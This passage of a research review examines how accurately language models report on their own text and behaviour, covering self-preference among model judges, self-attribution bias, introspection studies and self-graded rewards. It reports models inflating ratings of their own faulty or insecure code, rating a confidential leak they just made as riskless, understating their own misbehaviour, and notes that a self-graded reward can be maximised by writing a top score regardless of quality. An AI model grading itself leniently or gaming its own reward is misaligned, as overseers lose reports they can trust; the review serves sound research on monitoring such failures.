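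The average correlation between self-reports and human ratings was 0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.18. Noise in the ratings can't fully explain why the correlation was so low. People and judges agreed most on guardedness, so the models clearly differed in how guarded they were, but their self-reports did not match those differences. For example, Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, but people rated it the second most guarded of the 25 models.

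The models answered the statements very consistently. But Contreras also described scenarios and had the models choose among four responses, and these results ranked the models quite differently. For tendencies that both formats were meant to measure, the average correlation between the two formats was −0.07. A model's description of its style therefore seems to depend heavily on how the question is asked.

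One likely reason is that models tend to answer broad questions with generic claims to be helpful and harmless. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) observe this tendency in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, although they also observe that some models can name a specific behaviour they acquired in training.

### Verbosity and word counts

Self-reports came closest to matching human ratings on verbosity, with a correlation of 0.40. This is better than it looks, because noise in the human ratings of verbosity limited any correlation with them to about 0.56, but the estimate is uncertain, with an interval from −0.18 to 0.70. Much of the correlation seems to come from one model, GPT-5.4 Nano, which described itself as by far the least verbose of the 25 and was also rated least verbose by people. When Contreras left out each developer's models in turn, the correlation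 ranged from 0.20 to 0.47.

Self-reported verbosity hardly predicted how many words a model wrote. The correlation was 0.12, with an interval from −0.23 to 0.47, so a moderate relationship remains possible. The questionnaire did not test whether models know how long their answers are. Most of the verbosity statements concern disclaimers, introductions, background information and offers of further help, while statements about giving brief answers ended up in other groups. A model can write long answers without disclaimers or short ones that end with an offer to continue, and both could be consistent with its self-report.

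Counting these additions is a fairer test and gives slightly better results. Self-reported verbosity correlated at 0.26 with the number of disclaimers and at 0.35 with the number of offers to continue. Only the second correlation has an interval that excludes zero, and it barely does (0.01 to 0.64).

The judges' verbosity ratings correlated with word count at 0.87, so word count alone accounts for about three quarters of the differences between models in those ratings. For human ratings the correlation was 0.44, or about a fifth of the differences. Yet people and judges had rated the same statement, that the AI "provided more information than what was asked for". A longer fairy tale doesn't necessarily do that, so the judges seem to have treated length itself as verbosity.

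Judges may rely on length more than people do, as Contreras infers from the gap between 0.87 for judges and 0.44 for people, but the gap exaggerates the difference. People rated only 300 responses, and noise in their verbosity ratings limits any correlation with them to about 0.56. The 0.44 is nearly four fifths of that maximum, so without the noise it might be close to 0.8.

The judges' figure is a problem even if people do much the same. If a model reports that its reply contains nothing unnecessary and a judge calls the reply verbose, the judge may have reacted only to its length. A word count would provide nearly the same information with less computation, and neither the count nor the judge's verdict would show whether the model was right.

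Responsiveness raises a different concern about judges, because self-reports correlated with their ratings at 0.53 but with people's at only 0.18. The correlation with judges rose to 0.67 after Contreras controlled for length, formatting and exclamation marks, so these did not explain it. Judges and models may share an idea of what a helpful assistant sounds like, perhaps from training. This explanation is tentative, because the difference between the correlations with judges and with people was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04) in a test without correction for the other four tendencies. Still, checking these self-reports only against judges would have made them seem fairly accurate.

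### Originality, sentiment and style embeddings

Few studies seem to have checked how models describe the sentiment, topic, originality or diversity of their own text against embeddings, classifiers or human raters. The boldness scale in Contreras's questionnaire comes close to testing originality. Half of its ten statements concern things like unusual wording and unexpected examples, and people rated whether each response took an original approach. The correlation of 0.10 between models' answers and people's ratings suggests that a model's general claim to be original is weak evidence that its text is, but it doesn't show whether a model can tell that a particular story is original.

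*The Effect of Idea Elaboration on the Automatic Assessment of Idea Originality* (Domanti, Agnoli and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that question. The study collected 3,548 unusual uses for a shoe or a fork from ChatGPT-4o and 1,265 from 81 students, all in Italian. Two trained raters scored the ideas for originality from 1 to 5 without knowing where they came from. About nine months after producing its ideas, ChatGPT-4o scored the whole collection under the same instructions. It scored the ideas in separate requests, so the scores were not self-reports made straight after writing, and nothing in the design identified the ideas as its own.

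ChatGPT-4o rated its own ideas 3.49 on average, while the human raters gave them 1.99. Some of that gap comes from how each used the scale, since the human raters gave 94% of all ideas a 2. The rankings are more informative. The human raters ranked ChatGPT-4o's ideas between those of the more creative and the less creative half of the students, while ChatGPT-4o ranked its own ideas first.

Domanti and colleagues then cut each idea down to its core. A "portable Zen garden" in a shoe, for example, would lose its sand, pebbles and toothpick rake. ChatGPT-4o's average score for its own ideas fell to 2.06, about the same as its score for the less creative students (2.04) and well below its score for the more creative ones (2.78). Much of the originality in its earlier scores for its own ideas therefore came from the added detail. The human raters never scored the shortened versions, so it is unclear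 whether the added detail had influenced them too.

Embeddings could be used to check a model's description of its own style, but not by simply comparing the text with the description. Unlike ordinary embeddings, style embeddings are meant to represent how a text is written. Developers train most of them on contrasting pairs of texts, according to *STEB* (2026), a benchmark for style embeddings. One model learns to place texts by the same author close together even when their topics differ, which discourages it from relying on subject matter. A style embedding of the sentence "this letter is brisk and plain" would therefore represent how that sentence is written, not the style it describes.

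A researcher could instead collect passages that readers consider brisk and plain and passages they consider ornate, then check which group the letter is closer to. A classifier trained on ordinary embeddings should be enough for sentiment, as in Moghadasi's study.

Researchers have compared style embeddings with people's views of their own writing. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), participants edited text from a language model to make it sound like their own. The researchers chose a style embedding by testing how well six of them matched documents by the same person, and all six did much better than chance. *Beating the Style Detector* (2026) notes that participants in that experiment rated their edited texts as authentic even when the embedding still detected traces of the model. They may have missed those traces, or the embedding may respond to features that don't affect whether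 a text sounds like its author. The same uncertainty would arise if a style embedding contradicted a model's description of its own text.

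## Do models rate their own text too favourably?

ChatGPT-4o rated its own unusual uses for a shoe or a fork more highly than people did. A model may do this for two reasons. One is what researchers call self-preference, where the model likes the kind of text it writes and would choose it even without knowing who wrote it. The other is self-attribution bias, where the model rates a text higher because it appears in the model's own turn of the conversation, and would give the same words a lower score if a user had pasted them in. Grading the text in a new conversation can remove self-attribution bias but not self-preference.

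### Preferring one's own text

Early evidence of self-preference came from the automatic scoring of summaries. In *LLMs as Narcissistic Evaluators*, Liu, Moosavi and Lin (2023) tested 20 scoring programs built on models such as BART, T5 and GPT-2. Each program scored a summary by the probability its model assigned to the words. The programs tended to favour summaries by the model they were built on, especially when they had no human-written summary for comparison. This is close to inevitable, because a model writes by choosing tokens to which it assigns high probability, and the score is based on the same probabilities.

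In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to choose the better of two summaries of a news article, one of which the model had written itself. When two models each preferred their own summary to the other's, they couldn't both be right, so the test could detect bias without human ratings. All three models showed this bias. GPT-4 also identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy, and when further training changed how well a model recognised its own text, its self-preference changed in the same direction. Panickssery and colleagues therefore suspected that models favour their own text because they recognise it. The judgments were unstable, though. Swapping the order of the summaries reversed GPT-4's choice in 25% of cases and Llama 2's in 89%.

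A judge may also choose its own bad answer because it can't tell good answers from bad ones on that question. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separated this from favouritism. They took questions on which the judge's own answer was worse than a rival's and measured how strongly the judge voted for its own. Then they replaced that answer with an equally bad one from another model and measured again. They counted only the difference between the two measurements as self-preference.

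This control removed an average of 89.6% of the self-preference measured in repeats of earlier experiments. On the news summaries it reversed the result: GPT-4 voted for other models' inferior summaries more readily than for its own. But the average understates the remaining bias for some judges, because it includes judges that favoured the other model's answer, which count as reductions of more than 100%. For Qwen2.5-72B, the largest Qwen model in the study, 31% to 40% of the original effect remained on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and code, although each figure comes from 50 questions or fewer.

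### Own text or family text?

Self-preference, if it is real, may be limited to the model's own text or extend to a wider group of similar texts. In *CSWBench*, a creative-writing benchmark by Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), twelve models wrote stories in Chinese that sometimes switch into English. Two of these models, GPT-5.6-Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, also judged the stories without seeing which model had written each one. Three people scored a sample, and Jiang and colleagues measured how far each judge's scores exceeded the human scores.

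GPT-5.6-Sol overscored its own short stories by 0.450 points out of 20 relative to stories by other model families (95% interval 0.170 to 0.682). But it overscored stories by two related models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6-Terra, by 0.522 points. The difference was −0.072 (interval −0.345 to 0.161).

If GPT-5.6-Sol favoured its own stories because it recognised them, it should have given them a larger bonus than it gave to stories by other models in its family. The more likely cause is something the family shares, such as training data, a writing style or an idea of what makes a good story. The evidence doesn't rule out recognition, because the sample contained only 15 stories by GPT-5.6-Sol, and a judge that mistook its family's stories for its own would produce the same result.

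The finding also comes from one judge in one setting. DeepSeek-V4-Flash showed no clear favouritism, and GPT-5.6-Sol's interval for its own long stories ran from −1.370 to 1.482, too wide to be informative. The bias equals about a quarter of the gap between the best and worst models on short stories, and the ranking stayed the same when Jiang and colleagues excluded the GPT judge's scores for its own family.

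Evidence from medical questions also counts against recognition as the main cause. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), telling judges which model had written each answer reduced self-preference by about 8%. If recognition were the main cause, self-preference should have increased. Judges favoured answers from their own model family about as much as answers from the same model, but the family figure includes judges ranking their own answers, so it doesn't show a separate preference for related models. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites a finding that judges favour models that function similarly to them, so the preference may extend beyond families.

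*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed writing style as a factor by having ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each choose 20 story elements from a list of 200 ready-made sentences. The same models then rated the selections on a seven-point scale without being told which model had made them. Seven of the ten rated their own selections higher on average than the others', Kimi K2.6 by 1.09 points. But nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly. After Chae and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and excluded two judges that gave almost everything the same scores, the average bonus models gave their own selections was 0.003 points.

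The models had distinct preferences, since a simple classifier correctly identified which of the ten had made a selection in 51% of cases. Evidently, choosing the material was not enough to make a model overrate it. Wording and style therefore remain possible causes of the favouritism in other studies, though choosing items from a list is very different from writing a story.

### The same text in the model's own turn

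Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, kept the text the same and changed where it appeared. They tested ten models, the most advanced being GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in three arrangements:

- In the same turn, the model writes something and rates it within one response.
- In a later turn, the text appears as the model's earlier response, and the user then asks for a rating.
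- In a fresh context, a new conversation begins with the text in the user's message, and nothing implies that the model wrote it.

They also varied whether the model had really written the text or another source had supplied it.

The clearest results concern code, because tests can show whether it works. The models wrote fixes for real software problems that a weaker model had failed to solve, then rated the correctness of each fix out of ten. When GPT-5 rated its own code in a fresh context, its ratings separated working from faulty code almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.89 when it rated the code in the same turn as writing it, and to 0.92 when it did so in a later turn. Given a random pair of one working and one faulty fix, GPT-5 would rank them wrongly about 1 time in 9 in the same turn, compared with about 1 in 100 in a fresh context.

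The AUROC fell because the ratings of faulty code rose more than those of working code. A developer can correct for an equal rise by raising the pass mark, but not for a rise that is mainly in the ratings of faulty code. No reward depended on these ratings, so this inflation is separate from any that arises when a model's own ratings determine its reward.

Safety judgments shifted in the same direction. In one test, models had written insecure code after following malicious instructions hidden in the files they were editing. A model was five times as likely to approve such code when it was attributed to that model. In a simulation of office email, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated leaking a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh context, but 0 when it had just leaked the document. Extreme swings in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer.

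Khullar and colleagues found that letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason more before rating the risk of code did not consistently reduce the bias. Similarly, Roytburg and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning reduced self-preference in some judges but seemed to increase it in Qwen models.

The bias appeared in all ten models but not in every task. The prompts were short and simple, and newer models have since replaced those tested. It is unclear how large the effect is today, or how it develops over a long session in which a model repeatedly writes, tests and revises its work.

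### Telling a model that it is the author

Khullar and colleagues found that telling a model it had written some code shifted its ratings much less than placing the model's own code in its own turn. They showed models insecure code in a fresh context and either said that the model had written it, said that another model had, or didn't mention the author. Each model's average ratings in these three conditions were typically within half a point of one another on a ten-point scale.

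Chae and colleagues seem to contradict this. In their second experiment, judges re-rated pairs of story selections they had previously scored about equally, with each selection now labelled "your own selection" or "another language model". Judges scored selections labelled as their own 0.43 points higher on the seven-point scale, whether or not the label was true, and all ten judges shifted in that direction. Who had actually made the selection had almost no effect on the scores.

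The two effects are similar in size. A shift of 0.43 on a scale from 1 to 7 is about 7% of the range, and half a point on a scale from 0 to 10 is 5%. Khullar and colleagues consider the effect small compared with that of the model's own turn, while Chae and colleagues consider it important because only a label caused it. Judging story elements is also more subjective than judging the security of code. When Chae and colleagues repeated the test with research proposals, the label "your own" raised the overall rating by only 0.2 points on a ten-point scale and lowered the feasibility rating by 0.1. Stated authorship seems to have a small effect that varies with the task. Leaving the word "your" out of the request is still an easy way to avoid it.

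### Why tests on supplied text look too good

To find out whether a model can check its own work, developers usually test it on a fixed set of examples with known answers. This is convenient because every model can rate the same examples and nobody has to label new ones. But the model didn't write those examples, even if the prompt presents them as its own.

Claude Sonnet 4 scored an AUROC of 0.99 when it rated GPT-5's code under prompts that presented the code as its own, in both the same-turn and later-turn arrangements. GPT-5 scored 0.89 and 0.92 respectively on the same code. Because the two models may differ in how well they judge code, this comparison alone could mean that Claude Sonnet 4 is the better judge. Khullar and colleagues therefore had many pairs of models rate each other's code, and found that ratings were inflated mainly when a model rated its own.

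Suppose a developer tests a model on faulty code that it didn't write. The model rates the code 3 or 4 out of 10, so the developer decides to block anything it rates below 6. In use, the model writes faulty code and rates it 7, so the code passes. The test didn't reveal this problem because it included none of the model's own mistakes.

A test on supplied text can even get the direction of a model's bias wrong. When Khullar and colleagues presented supplied essays as the model's own, seven of the ten models rated the essays more harmful on average than in a fresh context. Gemma 3 27B raised its harm rating by 2.42 points. A developer relying on that result would conclude that these models are strict with themselves. Tests on supplied text do sometimes reveal leniency, as they did in some computer-use scenarios, but a good result is weak evidence of how a model will rate its own text.

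It is not known why real authorship matters so much. Khullar and colleagues infer that models recognise their own answers in some way. It may also be that a model tends to continue in a way that fits a solution it has just written, and does this less with a supplied solution it would not have written.

Planted mistakes can still show a related failure to correct errors in a model's own response. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) put the same error, such as the statement that 1 + 1 is 3, either in the user's message or at the start of the model's response, and then let the model continue. Fourteen open models without extended reasoning were on average 64.5% less successful at reaching the right answer when the error was in their own response.

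Part of this gap may have little to do with who wrote the text. A user's message calls for a reply, which gives the model an occasion to check it, but a model can end its own response after the error. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the gap by 89.3%, so the models were often able to correct themselves but had nothing to prompt them. Reasoning models, whose training texts contain many such corrections, showed little or no gap. Khullar and colleagues, by contrast, explicitly asked for a rating, so their models already had a prompt to check, which may be why further reasoning helped less.

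### Rating in a fresh context

The obvious remedy is to copy the text into a new conversation and ask for the rating there. For GPT-5's code, this made the difference between an AUROC of 0.89 and one of 0.99. The evidence is weaker for finding errors in longer texts. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, technical documents and presentation scripts by Claude Opus 4.6, and had the same model look for them in four ways:

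| Review | What the model saw | Planted errors found | Findings that were planted errors | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fresh context | Text only | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |
| One self-review | Whole conversation | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| Fresh context with request | Text and original request | 21.8% | 27.4% | 23.8% |
| Second self-review | Whole conversation and first review | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |

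F1 combines the two preceding percentages into one score. Reviewing in a fresh context scored clearly higher than a second review in the same conversation, but its small lead over a single self-review could easily be due to chance (p = 0.26). Song first reported a clear advantage over both, then withdrew part of the claim after excluding one run whose records could not be verified. The comparison is also imperfect because the model reviewed in English in the fresh context and in Korean in the original conversation.

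A more basic limitation is that Song also had Claude Opus 4.6 produce the errors deliberately. Deliberate errors may differ from unintentional ones, so the study doesn't show how much a fresh context helps with the latter.

Any benefit from starting a new conversation with the same model is limited, because the model gains no new knowledge. Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them to the models as someone else's. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them.

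A fresh context can also remove information needed to rate the text. A model that sees only the letter about the broken boiler can't know that the tenant asked for fewer than 200 words and no legal threats, or whether the dates match the tenant's records. In Song's study, self-review found 18% of the errors concerning a text's intended setting, compared with 13% for review in a fresh context, although Song did not test whether this difference was more than chance.

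One possible solution is to copy the request and any source material along with the text. Song's results don't support this, since the model did worse with the original request than without it, though that difference was also not quite significant (p = 0.057). In the code experiment, the fresh context included a description of the problem to be fixed, and the ratings were excellent. It therefore seems possible to keep the task and remove only the signs of authorship. But copying can't supply anything the model never wrote down, such as the fact that the repair deadline was a guess, if models have private access to such facts at all.

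Self-preference also persists in a fresh context. GPT-5.6-Sol overrated its family's stories without knowing who wrote them. A reviewer from another family avoids this bias, and in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) it was also more useful. There, one model answered questions, a reviewer accepted or rejected each answer, and the first model revised the rejected ones. Models reviewing their own answers caught the most errors, but they also rejected 35% of the correct answers, and accuracy did not improve significantly. They made 6.6 rejections for each useful correction, compared with 2.3 for a reviewer from another family, which produced the only significant gain in accuracy.

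That result also shows that self-assessment can be too harsh as well as too lenient, depending on the task and the instructions in the prompt. However, switching to a model from another family replaces the self-report with another judge's opinion, which reflects that judge's own preferences.

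## Does a model know itself better than an observer does?

The model may have guessed the repair deadline in the boiler letter. If it can tell that it guessed, its self-report gives the tenant information that no other reader of the letter has. If it can't, a second model could judge the deadline just as well from the letter alone, and perhaps better, because the first model is biased toward its own text.

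A model has privileged access if it has information about itself that an observer lacks. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) argue that a model introspects only if it learns about its internal states more reliably than a third party could using no more computation than the model. They compare introspection under weaker definitions to a person waking up, reading a thermometer that someone else used on them, and correctly reporting a fever. Anyone could have made the same report by reading the thermometer.

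### Predicting one's own answers

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, turned this idea into an experiment. With Llama 3.1 70B as the model to be predicted, it went as follows:

1. They gave Llama short prompts, such as a sentence to complete, and recorded a property of each answer, such as its second letter.
2. They trained Llama to state that property when asked what it would answer, without writing the answer first.
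3. They trained GPT-4o on the same kind of examples about Llama.
4. They tested both models on types of prompt that neither had trained on.

Llama predicted its own answers correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, the more capable model, predicted Llama's answers correctly only 31.8% of the time. With the roles reversed, GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o. More data did not close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples.

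Binder and colleagues then trained GPT-4o to answer more like Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without any new examples of self-prediction. On prompts where its answers had changed, its predictions matched the new answers 35.4% of the time and the old ones 21.7%.

The advantage was narrow. Before training, the models did about as well as a program that always named the most common answer. After training, they still did not beat that program on properties of longer outputs, such as the sentiment of a film review, the main character's name in a story or the length of a response. They also had no advantage in predicting whether they would give in to a user who challenged their answer. Llama was right about itself 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o was right about Llama 76.5%. These models are now old, and the experiment matters mostly for its method, which later studies have adopted.

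Binder and colleagues suggest that the models succeeded by self-simulation, meaning that the network computes its answer internally and then reads off the property in question. If a model were asked for the second letter of its completion of "Near the summits of Mount", its middle layers would compute "Fuji" and its later layers would extract "u". This is speculation, but it would explain the failures, because a network might compute one word this way but probably not a whole film review.

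Self-simulation is a limited kind of self-knowledge. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) accept in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that it involves privileged access, but they distinguish it from monitoring, in which a model represents facts about its own processing, such as having guessed an answer. The tenant would need the model to do monitoring. Simulation tells the tenant nothing new, because the letter is already written and the tenant can read its second character.

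The evidence for monitoring is weaker. In some experiments, researchers inserted a pattern representing a concept into a model's internal activity and asked whether the model noticed. Claude models sometimes did. Singh and colleagues added a condition in which only the prompt's wording pushed the model toward the concept. Four open models often reported this as tampering with their internal activity too, so they may have detected only that something was unusual.

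Similarity between models may also explain the self-prediction advantage. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an argument that models predict similar models better than dissimilar ones, and that a model is most similar to itself. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) offers some support. Li, Guo and colleagues trained several models to describe which inputs activate particular features inside Llama-3.1-8B. A judge gave Llama-3.1-8B's descriptions 76.2 out of 100, compared with 77.0 for those of its predecessor, Llama-3-8B, and 70.3 for those of Qwen3-8B. An observer from the same family can apparently describe a model's features as well as the model itself can. Similarly, GPT-5.6-Sol favoured its relatives' stories as much as its own.

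### Reporting the weights behind a decision

Predicting an answer doesn't require a model to say what led to it. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested whether GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini could do that. They invented 100 decision-makers, each with one kind of choice, such as Macbeth choosing between flats. Every option had five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, and each decision-maker preferred the option with the higher score:

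score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + w₄a₄ + w₅a₅

where a₁ to a₅ are the attributes on a common scale and w₁ to w₅ are random weights between −100 and 100. The models trained on 50 choices by each decision-maker but never saw the weights. Common sense was no help, because Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones.

Plunkett and colleagues then had the models make new choices and used logistic regression to estimate the weights they were actually using. In separate conversations, they asked the models to state those weights. Next they trained the models in reporting, using the correct weights for half of the decision-makers, and tested them on the other half. Finally, they tested for transfer with 100 new decision-makers, about whom the models had only their own assumptions, such as which cereal Jean Valjean would prefer. The table gives the correlations between stated and actual weights:

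| Weights | Training in reporting | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Acquired in the experiment | Before | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Acquired in the experiment | After | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| The model's own | Before | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| The model's own | After | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The original models, which had not trained on the choices, stated weights almost unrelated to those the trained models had acquired (0.10 and −0.01). The trained models had therefore learned something specific, which they could quantify without seeing their own choices.

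This does not show that the models knew more than an observer would. An observer with the same record of choices could estimate the weights by regression, as the researchers did. For the cereal question, another model might guess many of the weights, since the first model's assumptions probably come from common sense. Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether the models introspected. Training on the choices may have taught them to state matching weights without introspection.

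### A theory of AI assistants in general

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, added the missing comparisons with observers, using nine tests of behaviour that included demographic bias, giving in to pushback, exploiting a flawed scoring scheme, lying under pressure and misusing tools. They ran nine models from six developers, among them GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which they tested with and without reasoning.

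Each test covers a range of situations. In the pushback test, for example, the situations are academic subjects, and the researchers measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer in each subject when the user insisted on another. The model then predicted its rate for each subject, and its score was the correlation between predicted and measured rates. A model that gave the same prediction for every subject scored zero. The table shows averages over all tests and models:

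| Information given | Who predicted, and about whom | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Description of the situation | The model, about itself | 0.04 |
| Description of the situation | The model, about AI assistants in general | 0.16 |
| Descriptions of two situations | The model, choosing between them for itself | 0.22 |
| The model's record in other situations | The model, about itself | 0.19 |
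| The model's record in other situations | An outside analyst, about the model | 0.28 |
| Exact test questions | The model, about itself | 0.24 |
| Exact test questions | The model, about AI assistants in general | 0.28 |
| Exact test questions | Other models, each about itself (averaged) | 0.35 |

Asking a model how often it would misbehave was almost useless for predicting where it would do so. In the pushback test, Llama 3.3 70B put its own rate at 0% for every subject, so its answers couldn't be used to rank the subjects. Asking a model to choose between two situations worked better, perhaps because it didn't have to state an incriminating rate.

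More information improved the predictions, but it helped observers at least as much. The outside analyst, Claude Sonnet 4, predicted a model's behaviour from its record better than the model itself did, by 0.10 on average in matched comparisons (95% interval 0.02 to 0.19). Claude Sonnet 4 may be a better forecaster than some of the smaller models, but models also did no better with their own record than with another model's. Blandfort and Pawar found that predictions based on the exact questions had a correlation of 0.27 with the behaviour of the model that made them and 0.25 with the behaviour of the other models.

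These results would mean little if all models behaved alike, because a model would have nothing specific to know about itself. In the test of factual knowledge, only about 4% of the reliably measurable variation was specific to the model. The share was about 97% in a test where models act as airline agents and customers press them to break company policy, but that test had only seven scored situations, too few for a dependable correlation. The demographic bias test is more informative because it had a large model-specific share and 33 situations. In that test, predictions from the exact questions scored 0.26 whether the question was about the model or about AI assistants in general.

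Models may still have some self-knowledge. When they predicted their own behaviour from the exact questions, their predictions had a correlation of 0.12 (0.05 to 0.20) with that behaviour, even after Blandfort and Pawar controlled for how the other models behaved. The correlation could also come from models reading the questions well, which an observer could do too.

The clearest effect of asking a model about itself was a bias in its favour. In the six tests where a high rate is harmful, models predicted a rate for themselves 15 percentage points lower than for AI assistants in general. Direct self-reports were on average 19 points below the measured rate, and 42 points below it in a test of misuse under pressure. In the test of factual knowledge, where a high rate is good, models predicted a higher rate for themselves than for AI assistants in general. Blandfort and Pawar added the comparison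 with AI assistants in general after seeing the final test results, so it is more exploratory than the rest. Even so, asking about AI assistants in general seems to produce equally useful predictions with less understatement.

The three most capable models were not clearly better at direct self-report. Their advantage over the smaller models was 0.02 (interval −0.12 to 0.17), so a modest improvement remains possible. Training four models on their own records improved some predictions, but it also changed their behaviour, and the models partly described how they used to behave. The improvement did not carry over broadly to other behaviours.

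### Why the studies disagree

This seems to contradict Binder and colleagues, whose models kept up with changes in their own answers, but the difference in task may explain much of the conflict. A model can compute a short answer to one prompt inside its network, so training can teach it to report that answer. It does not compute a rate across many situations at any one moment, and Blandfort and Pawar suggest that training can only teach it to recite the rate. The weights in Plunkett and colleagues' study fall in between, since they apply to a whole class of choices but affect each one.

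Long responses raise the same difficulty as rates. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) looked for unexpected behaviour in responses to real user prompts, then edited the prompts to find the cause. For instance, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the parameters "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". They trained models to read their own transcripts and say whether a given edit would have changed their behaviour.

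The models improved, and the skill carried over to new kinds of prompts. But when Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B were each trained on data about both models, each predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. This lack of an advantage fits the self-simulation reading, because a model would often have to work through a long response internally to simulate the effect of an edit.

Task differences don't fully explain the conflicting results. Binder and colleagues and Li and colleagues both tested whether models could predict the influence of a hint in the prompt, but only Li and colleagues found an advantage for models predicting themselves. The two studies used different models and training, either of which could explain the difference. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for introspection, also reports privileged access in frontier models, though the ability does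 not carry over easily between models or tasks.

### Reports on text that already exists

Most of these studies concern future behaviour. Once a letter is written, though, a second model can see its word count, its tone and any breach of the instructions, so there is little reason to expect the model that wrote it to report these more accurately. The writer could only have an advantage on what the letter doesn't show, such as how sure it was of the deadline or which other dates it nearly wrote.

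Song, Lederman and colleagues tested whether models can report their own temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of tokens is. They asked two GPT and two Gemini models to write a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game) and then say whether their temperature was high or low. Whatever the real setting, the models nearly always answered "high" if they had been asked for a crazy sentence and "low" if they had been asked for a factual one. They were no more accurate about their own sentences than other models were, and none did better than guessing.

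Judging its own temperature is a hard test for a model, because the program applies the temperature when it picks a token, and the network never receives the setting as an input. The model would have to detect that its sentence contained words to which it had given a low probability. Models may be poor at such comparisons in general. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which models judged whether sentences were grammatical, and each model's judgments matched its own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

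In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3 70B to predict whether their own and each other's answers were correct. They measured confidence by the probability each model gave to the word "yes", not by a number it wrote. When the models were given the answers, Qwen was the better predictor for both sets, including Llama's. This was probably because Qwen was better at answering the questions itself, scoring 83.5% to Llama's 78.3%. When the models were given only the questions, which removes most of that advantage, the two did about equally well on each other and on themselves.

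The result was similar for smaller models without additional training. Llama-3.1-8B predicted the correctness of Qwen2.5-7B's answers with an AUROC of 0.66, while Qwen itself reached 0.57. A more knowledgeable second model therefore seems better than the model that wrote an answer at telling a user whether it is right.

However, averages may hide a real advantage, because models tend to get the same questions wrong. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, trained simple classifiers to predict from a network's internal activity whether a model would answer a question correctly. Another model's activity was about as useful as the model's own on ordinary sets of questions, but where the two models' results differed, the model's own activity was consistently more useful for factual knowledge, though not for mathematics. Models differ in which facts they remember, but much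 the same calculations are difficult for all of them.

Models can act on such information to some extent. In *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim research report, models either answered a question or passed it to a teammate. Most models were more likely to answer questions they had previously got right. The correlation between their choices and their earlier results was at most 0.32, and cues such as the length of the question may explain part of it. The experiment did not test whether another model could have made the same choices from the questions alone.

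Explanations provide the best evidence that a model can put something private into words. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had models answer questions such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain their answers. A second model then predicted what the first would say about a similar patient, both with and without the explanation. The measure is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

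gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For the top three models in each of five families, the average gain was 30% to 36%. Mayne and colleagues then replaced each explanation with one written by a different family's model that had given the same answer. The gain fell in every family, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, so the replacement explanations preserved 88% to 95% of it. Part of the drop may be due to the original model's written reasoning, which the other model had not seen, since the drop was smallest for Gemma 3, the only family without such reasoning.

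Some explanations were also worse than none, and depending on the model, 5% to 15% of explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one scenario, for example, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car hit four men rather than swerve into four women, and explained that it would not intervene when the numbers were equal. When the car was heading for four women instead, it chose to swerve into four men.

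The repair deadline is a question of factual memory, and Ashuach and colleagues found that a model's own internal activity has an advantage on such questions. But they read that activity with a classifier, and the tenant sees only the stated 90%. To test whether that figure reflects information that only the model has, a researcher could ask a second, equally knowledgeable model how likely each deadline is to be right, then compare how well the two models' figures separate right deadlines from wrong ones.

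## What happens when a model's own grade is its reward?

Most of the self-grades described so far did not affect the model's reward. A developer could use them in training, since reinforcement learning needs a score for every output and a model can grade its own work with almost no extra compute. In the simplest design, the grade is the reward. The model writes the letter to the landlord, gives it 8 out of 10, and receives a reward of 0.8.

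If the letter deserves a 5, an honest grade earns 0.5 and a grade of 10 earns 1. A grade of 10 would earn 1 even if the page were blank, because the reward depends only on the number the model writes at the end.

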